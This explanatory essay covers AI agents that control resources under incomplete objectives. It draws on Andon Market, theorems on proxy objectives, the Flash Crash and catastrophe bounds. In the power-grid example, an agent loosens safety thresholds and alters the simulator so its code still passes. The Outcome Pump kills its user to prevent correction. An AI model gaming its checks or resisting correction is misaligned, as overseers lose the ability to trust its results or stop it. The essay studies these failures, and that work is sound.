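# What happens when capable agents with poor instructions control large resources

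## The problem and its terms

The founders of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The agent ordered too many candles, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* put the shop's early loss at $13,000.

The instruction may have been too vague, since "turn a profit" leaves nearly everything about how to run a shop undecided. The agent may be a poor buyer, or it may have been pursuing something other than profit. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and we can't tell from the candles alone which one is right.

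A problem arises when someone gives a capable agent control of something valuable but leaves much out of the instructions. Shareholders have long had this problem with managers, and clients with brokers. AI systems have made it more pressing because people now let them spend money, run businesses and alter other computer systems, and because these systems can search through many more ways of meeting a goal than the person who wrote it considered.

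### Principal, agent, stock, objective, proxy, authority

A *principal* is the person or organization an agent acts for. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) count users, system designers and companies as principals. An *agent* is whoever or whatever chooses the actions, such as an employee, a trading program or an AI system. The *resource stock* is everything the agent can use or change, such as money, goods, computing power, passwords or raw matter. It is usually larger than the budget. A shop manager's stock, for example, also includes the staff's working hours and the suppliers' goodwill.

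The *objective* is the goal as the principal gave it, in words, code, training data or a reward (a numerical score that a learning system adjusts itself to raise). It doesn't include anything the principal had in mind but didn't communicate. The objective very often contains a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, as exam marks stand in for learning.

*Authority* is what the principal has permitted the agent to use or do, not what the agent is able to do. A house-sitter with the keys can open every drawer, even if the owners only asked them to water the plants. With software, the gap between permission and ability is easy to overlook, because a debit card works for any purchase the balance will cover, whatever the account owner intended.

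Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put most of these pieces into one small model, which they illustrate with a recommendation system, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. The company behind it cares about four quantities: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). What the company wants is the sum,

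U = A + B + C + D.

Users have limited attention and the screen has limited room, so the four cannot all grow without end. The model expresses this as a constraint:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to raise only A and B. The company is the principal, the software is the agent, a score built from A and B is the proxy, and the bound of 100 stands for the resource stock.

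### Three sources of unintended outcomes

An outcome that nobody wanted can come from a wrong or incomplete objective, a badly executed plan, or an agent whose aims differ from the principal's.

*Misspecification* means giving an agent an objective that rewards something other than what the principal wants. For example, a call centre pays its staff for each call they finish, and they hang up on customers with long questions. *Underspecification* means leaving something the principal cares about out of the objective, as when a traveller asks for the cheapest flight and has to spend the night in an airport. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. They read his wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted, because he also wanted to be able to eat.

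In an *execution failure*, the agent has an acceptable objective but carries out the plan wrongly, as when a shopper with a clear list comes home with salt instead of sugar. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, on an AI agent that ran its café in Stockholm. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. A better-worded goal would hardly have helped, since the order made no sense under any plausible reading of the goal the agent already had.

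The remaining possibility is an agent with aims of its own. A mechanic recommends repairs that the car does not need because he earns more that way, though he understands what the customer wants and does the work competently. AI researchers call this worry misalignment risk. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the concern that an AI system will pursue a goal different from the one its creators meant to instil, and will do so with superhuman competence. This can happen because developers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards rather than writing a goal into it line by line, and the system may come out of training with a different goal from the one they intended.

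Writers on AI do not always distinguish a bad objective from a disloyal agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the gap between the proxy and the principal's real goal as a conflict between principal and agent, because an agent that pursues the proxy has, in effect, a different objective. That is a reasonable way to set up a model, but it hides a practical difference. If an entirely obedient agent that made no mistakes would still produce a bad outcome, the fault lies in the objective, and the principal can repair it by writing a better one. Writing a better objective will not help if the agent was never pursuing the one it was given.

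By that test the surplus candles look mostly like an execution failure, because unsold stock reduces profit and an obedient, competent buyer would not have ordered it. The objective was doubtful too. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as part store and part social experiment, and the founders told reporters they wanted to see what happens when an AI agent manages people, so profit was at best a proxy for their goal. Nothing in The Star's account suggests that the agent had aims of its own, but one outcome is weak evidence, because an agent that secretly favoured a candle supplier would have left the same surplus.

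### Why capability and the size of the stock matter separately

A more capable agent can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and the resources it controls determine how much damage each mistake does. A principal can often choose capability and resources separately, by picking a stronger or weaker agent and giving it a larger or smaller budget, though people tend to treat them as one thing, "power".

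The recommendation model illustrates the difference with numbers. Suppose the system tries only to raise A + B. It starts with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, which uses the whole allowance of 100, and no quantity can fall below zero. The company's total starts at 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four quantities equal 5. A weak system that can go no further has helped the company. A stronger one continues, because it can still raise A + B, and ends with A and B at about 7.1 and C and D at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Both systems had the same objective, but the stronger one harmed the company because it could reach a state that the weaker one could not.

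If the stock is larger, with the allowance raised from 100 to 400 and all the starting values doubled, every resulting figure doubles. The system makes the same mistake of going too far, but the fall from the best point to the end point is now about 11.7 instead of about 5.9.

A more capable agent usually has fewer execution failures (a better buyer, for example, orders fewer useless eggs), but it is also more likely to find cases where its objective differs from what the principal wants. Whether it is safer therefore depends on which source of trouble is larger in a given case. Controlling more resources does not reduce mistakes in this way, although it does allow larger gains.

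Outside the model, an agent's capability and its resources are not fully independent. Money buys advice, labour and computing power, so large resources can make an agent more capable. A capable agent can also increase its resources by trading well or by gaining access that nobody meant it to have, and a small initial budget then no longer limits the losses it can cause.

### Two meanings of "incoherent"

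People call both agents and instructions incoherent, and they mean two different things by it.

In one sense, "incoherent" describes errors that vary from one run to the next. If an agent does the same stock-taking job ten times and over-orders candles every time, its error is consistent. If it over-orders candles once, forgets the soap the next time and pays an invoice twice the time after that, Hägele and colleagues call its error *error-incoherent*. They measure the share of a system's error that comes from such variation.

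In the other sense, the word describes preferences that contradict each other, so that no single ranking of outcomes can represent them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has *inconsistent preferences*. If they start with cocoa, they will pay a little to swap it for coffee, then a little more for tea, and more again to get back to cocoa. They end up with the drink they started with and less money. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

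Groups can have inconsistent preferences even when none of their members do. Suppose a shop has three owners. One ranks candles first, then books, then mugs. Another ranks books first, then mugs, then candles. The third ranks mugs first, then candles, then books. By two votes to one, they prefer candles to books, books to mugs, and mugs to candles. This is called Condorcet's paradox. If an agent takes instructions from all three owners, then whichever product it stocks, two of them would prefer a different one.

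Neither kind of incoherence implies the other. A program that cycles through tea, coffee and cocoa in the same way on every run has inconsistent preferences but no error-incoherence. A clerk who knows what the shop needs but occasionally misreads a figure has error-incoherence but consistent preferences. A principal can reduce random errors by having the work done several times and comparing the results, but repetition doesn't resolve a contradictory instruction. Error-incoherence is also a feature of the agent's performance, whereas inconsistent preferences may well be the principal's own.

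### What agents can do, and what people let them do

The best-known measure of how capable AI agents are is the 50% time horizon of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time people need for the software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. A system with a one-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take people an hour, however long the system itself takes. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the growth rate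 of the horizons hardly changed. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), dates from 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who credits the figures to The Information, recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, though most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Results on ordinary work are much more modest. In October 2026, on OpenAI's own figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed without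 help 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data of this kind that the benchmark badly overstates real ability; at a stricter success rate of 80%, Faisal reports, Naam's figures are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. What people trust agents with varies just as widely. At Andon Market the agent had its $100,000, and it chose the products and set the prices, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes. Andon Labs' agents have also interviewed and hired café staff on their own, according to Fortune (2026), and in August the shop's agent decided to fire an employee, as Barmann reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026). At the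 AI company Anthropic, by contrast, human researchers remain in control of AI development and use the models largely as research assistants, according to METR's findings in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The gap between benchmark and workplace performance matters a good deal when instructions are vague. In one of the tasks without a checkable answer in METR's update, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Following an underspecified objective takes similar judgement, because the agent has to work out what the principal would have wanted in cases the text does not cover. A week-long horizon on checkable software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely fill the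 gaps in a loose instruction.

### The order of the decisions

A principal who hands over a stock of resources faces a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The principal first writes the objective and looks for what it leaves out, because the omissions determine how capable an agent can safely pursue it. Tests of a candidate agent can then show whether it errs in the same direction each time or at random. The results affect the terms of the delegation: what the agent may do alone, what it must ask about, and who can stop it. Next, a trial with small sums exposes mistakes while they are still cheap, and the principal often has to rewrite the objective as a result. Once the agent runs at full scale, the main task is to limit errors of execution. If the outcome is still bad, somebody has to judge whether anyone intended it, and if so, who.

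This order assumes that the principal can learn from a failure and try again. Some handovers are so large that a single mistake would be permanent, so the principal has to decide beforehand whether to go ahead.

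## Writing the objective and finding what it leaves out

Anyone could see afterwards what King Midas had left out of his wish. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that wording wishes more carefully will not be enough to prevent such omissions. He makes the case with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump.

The pump contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It has no mind and does not understand English. A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. He holds up a photo of her so that the pump's scanners can identify her, and sets the goal as increasing her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which meets the goal. If he rules out explosions and tries again, she falls from a second-storey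 window and breaks her neck.

Each patch rules out one bad way to meet the objective and leaves the others open. The man never thought of the explosion, because people don't consider plans they would find appalling. The person who writes an objective is therefore badly placed to see what is missing from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls results like the explosion perverse instantiation. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.

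That conclusion depends on how widely the agent searches. A very short instruction is enough for a firefighter to rescue someone's mother alive, partly because firefighters share our values and partly because they consider only a few ordinary ways into a building. The pump searches every future that physics allows. An agent between the two may need a longer instruction than the firefighter and a much shorter one than the pump, with the length depending on how capable the agent is.

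In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay was about how much an AI system would have to *want*. He rejects the common reading that it predicts advanced AI systems would fail to understand what people value. An agent that can predict that the man wants his mother alive is still dangerous if it acts only on her distance from the building.

### A model of an incomplete objective

We can't tell from the story when an omission does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built the model behind the recommendation example to answer that question.

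In this model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the principal cares about. The principal's utility U(s) is continuous and increases with every attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses some of the limited resources. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

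The principal cannot write down everything that matters. Economists face the same problem with contracts, which never cover every case. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also relates writing reward functions to economists' work on principals and agents. In the model, the proxy Ũ includes only J of the L attributes (J < L) and increases with each of them. The agent starts from the state s⁽⁰⁾, changes it gradually while staying within the possible states, and eventually makes Ũ as high as possible. The principal knows nothing else about how the agent behaves, so the results hold for any method of optimisation.

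### The two theorems

*Theorem 1.* If the agent's path settles at some state s\*, then s\*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy does not include.

Every attribute missing from the proxy objective ends up at its minimum. If one settled above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the agent would not have finished optimizing.

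This suggests a way to look for omissions. A principal can list everything that draws on the same stock, suppose that whatever the objective leaves out falls to its minimum, and ask whether the result would be tolerable. Sometimes it would be, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note. For example, if the company behind the recommendation system cared only a hundredth as much about content diversity and community well-being as about revenue and engagement, driving diversity and well-being to zero would raise its utility from about 2.1 to 14.1.

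Their other theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. They call optimisation *u-costly* if pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value always brings the principal's utility down to u or lower. (If the proxy only comes close to its ceiling from time to time, utility must keep returning to u or lower.)

*Theorem 2.* The set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every such proxy Ũ and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

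Informally, if an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, the principal can end up arbitrarily badly off. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it leaves out at least one.

The condition requires the set of states that are both possible and acceptable, meaning that they give the principal at least u, to be *compact*. A compact set includes its own edges and does not extend to infinity, so a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable.

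Because the set of possible, good-enough states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the agent can move from that state to another by taking a little from an attribute the proxy omits and giving it to one the proxy includes. The new state scores higher than every good-enough state, so it cannot be good enough. An agent that keeps raising its score therefore has to leave the good-enough states. The argument works for every u, so the principal is not safe at any level.

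Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the set is not compact, it is possible to write an incomplete proxy that the agent can pursue forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Suppose a principal has two bank accounts and cares only about their total, but tells the agent to raise the balance of one. The agent transfers money into that account without end, and the other goes further and further into overdraft, but the total stays the same. The objective leaves out half of what matters, yet this does no harm because the gain in one account can always offset an equal loss in the other.

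That kind of perfect substitution is unusual. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the extra utility it yields for each extra unit of stock it uses. Suppose U and C are sums with a separate term for each attribute, and every ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some fixed positive amount. The set is then compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and approaches zero. Most goods behave roughly like this. The tenth loaf of bread, for example, is worth less than the first.

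### The recommendation system in numbers

In the recommendation example, utility is the sum of the four attributes and their squares may total at most 100, so an attribute with value x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement therefore raises utility at that stage, and the designers' proxy of A + B is the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the four sensitivities are equal and moving more resources no longer raises utility, but the proxy still rewards the system for doing so.

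| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy, A + B | Utility as a sum | Utility as a sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 7.07 | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.16 | −5.3 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | no lower limit |

By the time the system reaches (7, 7, 1, 1), the company has lost everything it gained. The system then gives up the remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score from 14 to 14.14, an increase of about one per cent.

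When utility is a plain sum, the loss is limited. Letting C and D fall below zero would not deepen it, because the constraint squares them and a negative value uses up the allowance just as a positive one does. The system would stop at zero anyway. The unlimited loss of Theorem 2 needs a principal who cannot do without any of the attributes, and logarithms express that:

U = ln A + ln B + ln C + ln D.

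The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, and no amount of revenue can offset that fall. With C and D at 0.01, utility is about −5.3, and at 0.0001 it is about −14.5. Measuring each attribute by its logarithm makes the example fit the theorem exactly. None of the four logarithms can exceed ln 10, about 2.3, so if utility is at least u, none can be lower than u − 6.9. The acceptable region is therefore bounded.

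Floors help in both versions. If something outside the system's control keeps diversity and well-being from falling below 3, the system ends with A and B at about 6.4. Utility is then 18.8 as a sum or 5.9 as a sum of logarithms. Both are higher than at the start, though the objective is as incomplete as before.

### What the theorems assume

Both proofs rely on the agent gaining something when it takes from a missing attribute. If the attributes don't compete, the agent has no reason to reduce the missing one. A shop's agent whose goal is profit can save money by cutting staff hours, but it gains nothing by making the neighbours less friendly. It also has no reason to protect the neighbours' goodwill, so it may damage that goodwill by accident, but it won't keep trying to reduce it.

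Attributes may also start to compete only when the stock runs short. If the recommendation system had started from (1, 1, 1, 1), which uses 4 of the 100 units, it could have raised A and B to 7 each without changing C or D, and utility would have risen from 4 to 16. A principal who watched only this period would think the objective was fine. Attributes can also start to compete when a more capable agent has new options. The mother's life did not compete with her distance from the building until an explosion became one of the ways to increase that distance.

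The theorems describe the long run, as the agent pushes its score towards the maximum. A system that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have served the company perfectly, but it is hard to know when to stop. The proxy rises the whole way, from 2 to 10 to 14 to 14.14, so it can't be used to tell when utility has peaked. Somebody would have to watch diversity and well-being, which the designers left out because they were hard to measure.

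An objective can also fail without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that rewards what the principal wants but adds a small reward for something that is only a means to it. In its main example, the agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one, where the proxy gives a large reward M. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the intermediate goal earns M/20 on average, which over time adds up to more than going on would earn.

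Suppose M is 100 and each trip to the final goal takes a thousand steps. Going for the final goal then earns 0.1 per step and staying put earns 5, so the agent never gets there. Similarly, a sales team that earns large bonuses for rare contracts and small ones for meetings may hold many meetings. This result still assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over a long time. Searching the objective for missing items would not reveal the problem, so the principal also has to ask what each reward would lead to if the agent pursued it alone.

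### Two ways to repair an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. They assume that the set in Theorem 2 is compact, that utility and the constraint are smooth, and that each further improvement adds less utility and uses more resources than the last.

One is an objective that refers to the full state of the world. The proxy still mentions only some attributes, but the agent must hold all the others at their starting values. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the principal, because nothing else has changed. In the recommendation example, however, holding C and D at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, so A and B cannot rise at all and the system is useless, though harmless. If it starts instead at (1, 1, 5, 5), which leaves more resources unused, it can raise A and B to 5 each and reach the best possible total of 20.

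The condition is hard to meet because the agent has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed for it. If the principal could list them, they could have included them in the objective. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. The principal reviews what has happened so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because an agent might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the next review. Against the worst possible agent, the best policy is to switch it off at once.

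The guarantee needs several further conditions:

- The agent must not waste anything, so that whatever it takes from a missing attribute goes to one that the proxy mentions.
- The proxy must consist of the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment, the ones the principal would most like to see increase.
- The agent must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews.
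- The agent must not interfere with the principal's ability to change the objective.

Theorem 3 shows that, under these conditions, every small improvement in the proxy also improves the principal's utility. The company can begin with A + B as its proxy. If its next review comes late, when A = B = 6, then C and D are at about 3.7 and utility is 19.5, a little past its peak. Diversity and well-being now have the higher sensitivities, so the company should replace revenue and engagement with them in the proxy.

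Yudkowsky's story shows how the condition about interference can fail. The Outcome Pump has a Regret Button and is set to make any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. The button was itself a proxy for regret, because it recorded only whether he pressed it.

Either remedy alone only makes the principal better off than at the start, while using both together reaches the best possible state. At each review, the principal puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the agent holds everything else fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the company might first name A and C, which settle at 5 each and bring the total to 18. Naming B and D next brings it to 20. However, both sets of conditions must hold at once, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to meet in practice.

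### The sell program of 6 May 2010

A missing attribute can do damage even when the agent is a simple program that optimises nothing. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the trigger to a single automated order in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash*.

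The order came from a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed. It wanted protection against a fall in the shares it held, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program paced its sales to aim for 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

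Writing such an objective took very little effort. The CFTC explains that investors choose a trading algorithm from a drop-down menu with a few clicks, and can set a time period and a maximum share of the volume. According to Financial Planning, the trader picked one that took only volume into account. Andrei Kirilenko, then a CFTC economist, called it an unfortunate selection for a market already under stress.

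On most days, volume was a sensible proxy for liquidity, the supply of people ready to trade near the current price. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, describes the volume rule as a way of adapting to market liquidity. Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, and a seller who takes a small share of it hardly disturbs the price. That afternoon the buyers disappeared, but volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, according to the 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues. Under a 9% rule, the program sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 trade and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 trade, even if the price is collapsing.

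Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price of the E-mini fell 5.1%. At the lowest point, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Meanwhile the disorder had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 in about four minutes.

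This was underspecification. The company did want to sell 75,000 contracts, and the program sold them, but the instruction left out the price, which the company presumably also cared about. A minimum price would have worked like the floors in the model, by limiting how far the missing attribute could fall. The drawback is that a program that stops selling when prices drop leaves the fund without its protection when it wants it most.

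### How much of the crash the program caused

The regulators' staffs treated the order as the trigger in a market that was already unsettled. The commissions themselves took no position on the staffs' findings, which several parties disputed.

CME Group defended the order as legitimate and in line with market practice. By its figures, the order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and more than half of it went through while prices were rising. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash, though the exchange had an interest in defending its own market.

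These figures are consistent with the regulators' account. If the program sold 35,000 contracts on the way down, it sold the other 40,000, or 53%, afterwards. A small share of total sales is also weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the volume in such a market comes from traders who buy and sell within the day and try not to hold much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other buyers had to take most of the 35,000, and they could demand a lower price.

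The data company Nanex blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and not on Waddell & Reed, as Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports. Nanex also argued that the program never placed orders at prices that buyers were already offering, which would mean that it waited for buyers and did not push the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had Waddell & Reed's own trading records, undercut this argument when they found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. According to the 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price ahead of slower traders.

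In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to trade. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the full record of orders, millisecond by millisecond. They found that sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no connection with later price movements, and they thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. Their data were consistent with the regulators' explanation, a large and clumsy sale in an unsettled market.

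Aldrich and colleagues are careful about how much this proves, because nobody can rerun the day and researchers do not have the specifications of the other trading programs. They also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to arrive late just as the crash started. The recovery began soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started to label those reports as late. They could not tell whether the delays had frightened traders away or were only a symptom of the rush. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer suggestive evidence of another contributing cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

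The sale probably played a real part in the crash, but nobody has measured how large. It is much easier to establish that the instruction left something out, and this omission mattered to Waddell & Reed regardless of who started the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen found that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller who trades in one market and relies on the buyers there. A minimum price a few per cent below the market would have stopped the program from selling during the worst of the fall.

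## Deciding how capable an agent the objective can bear

Waddell & Reed's program could do little except sell faster or slower. An agent able to borrow, negotiate with other traders or write new software would have had many more ways to sell 75,000 contracts, and some might have done more harm than the crash did. So a principal who suspects an objective is incomplete has to decide how capable an agent to give it to.

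Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy study this choice in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by pursuing almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what the principal wants. While the attribute model in the previous section shows when an omission does harm, their model quantifies how much a principal would have to specify to be safe.

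### The power-grid agent

A *consequentialist* objective scores only the outcome, while a *deontological* objective scores the agent's actions, as when developers train a system to copy what people do. With a consequentialist objective, a principal can ask for something nobody knows how to do, such as curing a cancer. Because nobody knows how, the principal cannot list the acceptable methods in advance.

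Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company whose coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

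An agent that changed the code at random would do much less damage, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. The company could forbid this trick once somebody thought of it, but, as with the patched wishes, others would remain.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Every outcome in the model has a true reward between −1 and 1, which represents what the principal wants. The model compares two ways of acting in ignorance.

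An *uninformed policy* is a way of behaving that reflects no knowledge of the world or the principal's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and stays down, which is useless but harmless. The *contemporary value* is the best average reward that an uninformed policy can achieve. For the utility company, this is the value of running the grid as people run it now.

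An *uninformed reward* is a goal that reflects no such knowledge, pursued by an agent that does understand the world. Suppose a superintelligent robot tries to maximise the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would rearrange its surroundings into whatever pattern scores highest, and that pattern would probably contain nothing people value. The *primordial value* is the best average reward from pursuing an uninformed goal. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where it is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

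They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold, which can be as high as the contemporary value or as low as the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the rewards behind it. If a principal sets the threshold at the top of this range, even leaving things slightly worse than before counts as catastrophic. "Catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning only when the threshold is well below the value of doing nothing.

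### How much information a safe objective needs

An outcome's *expected attainability* is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome, V the threshold and b the low baseline (the primordial value plus half a standard deviation). If the agent's average reward is at least V, then under the theorem's assumptions the objective must contain at least

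I ≥ D(V‖b) ÷ p

bits of information about the true reward. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The divergence D measures how far apart the threshold and the baseline are:

D(V‖b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the two terms are about 2.82 and −0.49, so D is about 2.3 bits.

| Highest expected attainability | Minimum information | As a file |
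|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | under one byte |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | about 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits | about 290 terabytes |

A simple case explains the division by p. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and in each group one outcome in every hundred is good. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the principal has to write the objective before learning which. The agent will then choose the outcome in that group that the objective ranks highest. Raising the chance that this outcome is good from 1% to 50% takes about 2.3 bits per group, and the principal must do this for all 1,000 groups. The objective therefore gets longer as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable.

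The size of the bound depends almost entirely on attainability. Lowering the baseline a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only raises D from 2.3 to 5.6 bits. At an attainability of one in a million, the requirement is easy to meet. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million such choices could in principle be enough. At an attainability of one in 10¹⁵, no company could collect enough answers. The theorem is therefore a problem only for principals whose agents face a world so unpredictable that nobody can count on reaching any particular outcome.

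Marklund and colleagues think that real tasks are like this. In their grid example, an outcome is the entire record of prompts, data and logs that the agent will ever see. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might take millions or billions of terabytes. But the principal only needs to identify some acceptable outcome, and if one in a hundred is acceptable, doing so takes fewer than seven bits. It would take a terabyte only if acceptable outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They may be that rare among all conceivable records, since nearly every random record is noise. But records that detailed will often differ only in trivial ways, which is a problem for another of the theorem's assumptions.

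### Which assumptions do the work

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. People, however, generalize from one case to similar ones. An employee who hears that a blackout on Tuesday would be a disaster can infer that a blackout on Wednesday would be one too.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and consider an extreme form of generalisation. They sort outcomes into cells, with the same reward for every outcome in a cell and independent rewards for different cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a world without chance, if either all or none of a cell's outcomes are attainable, the cell is no easier to reach than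 any single outcome in it.

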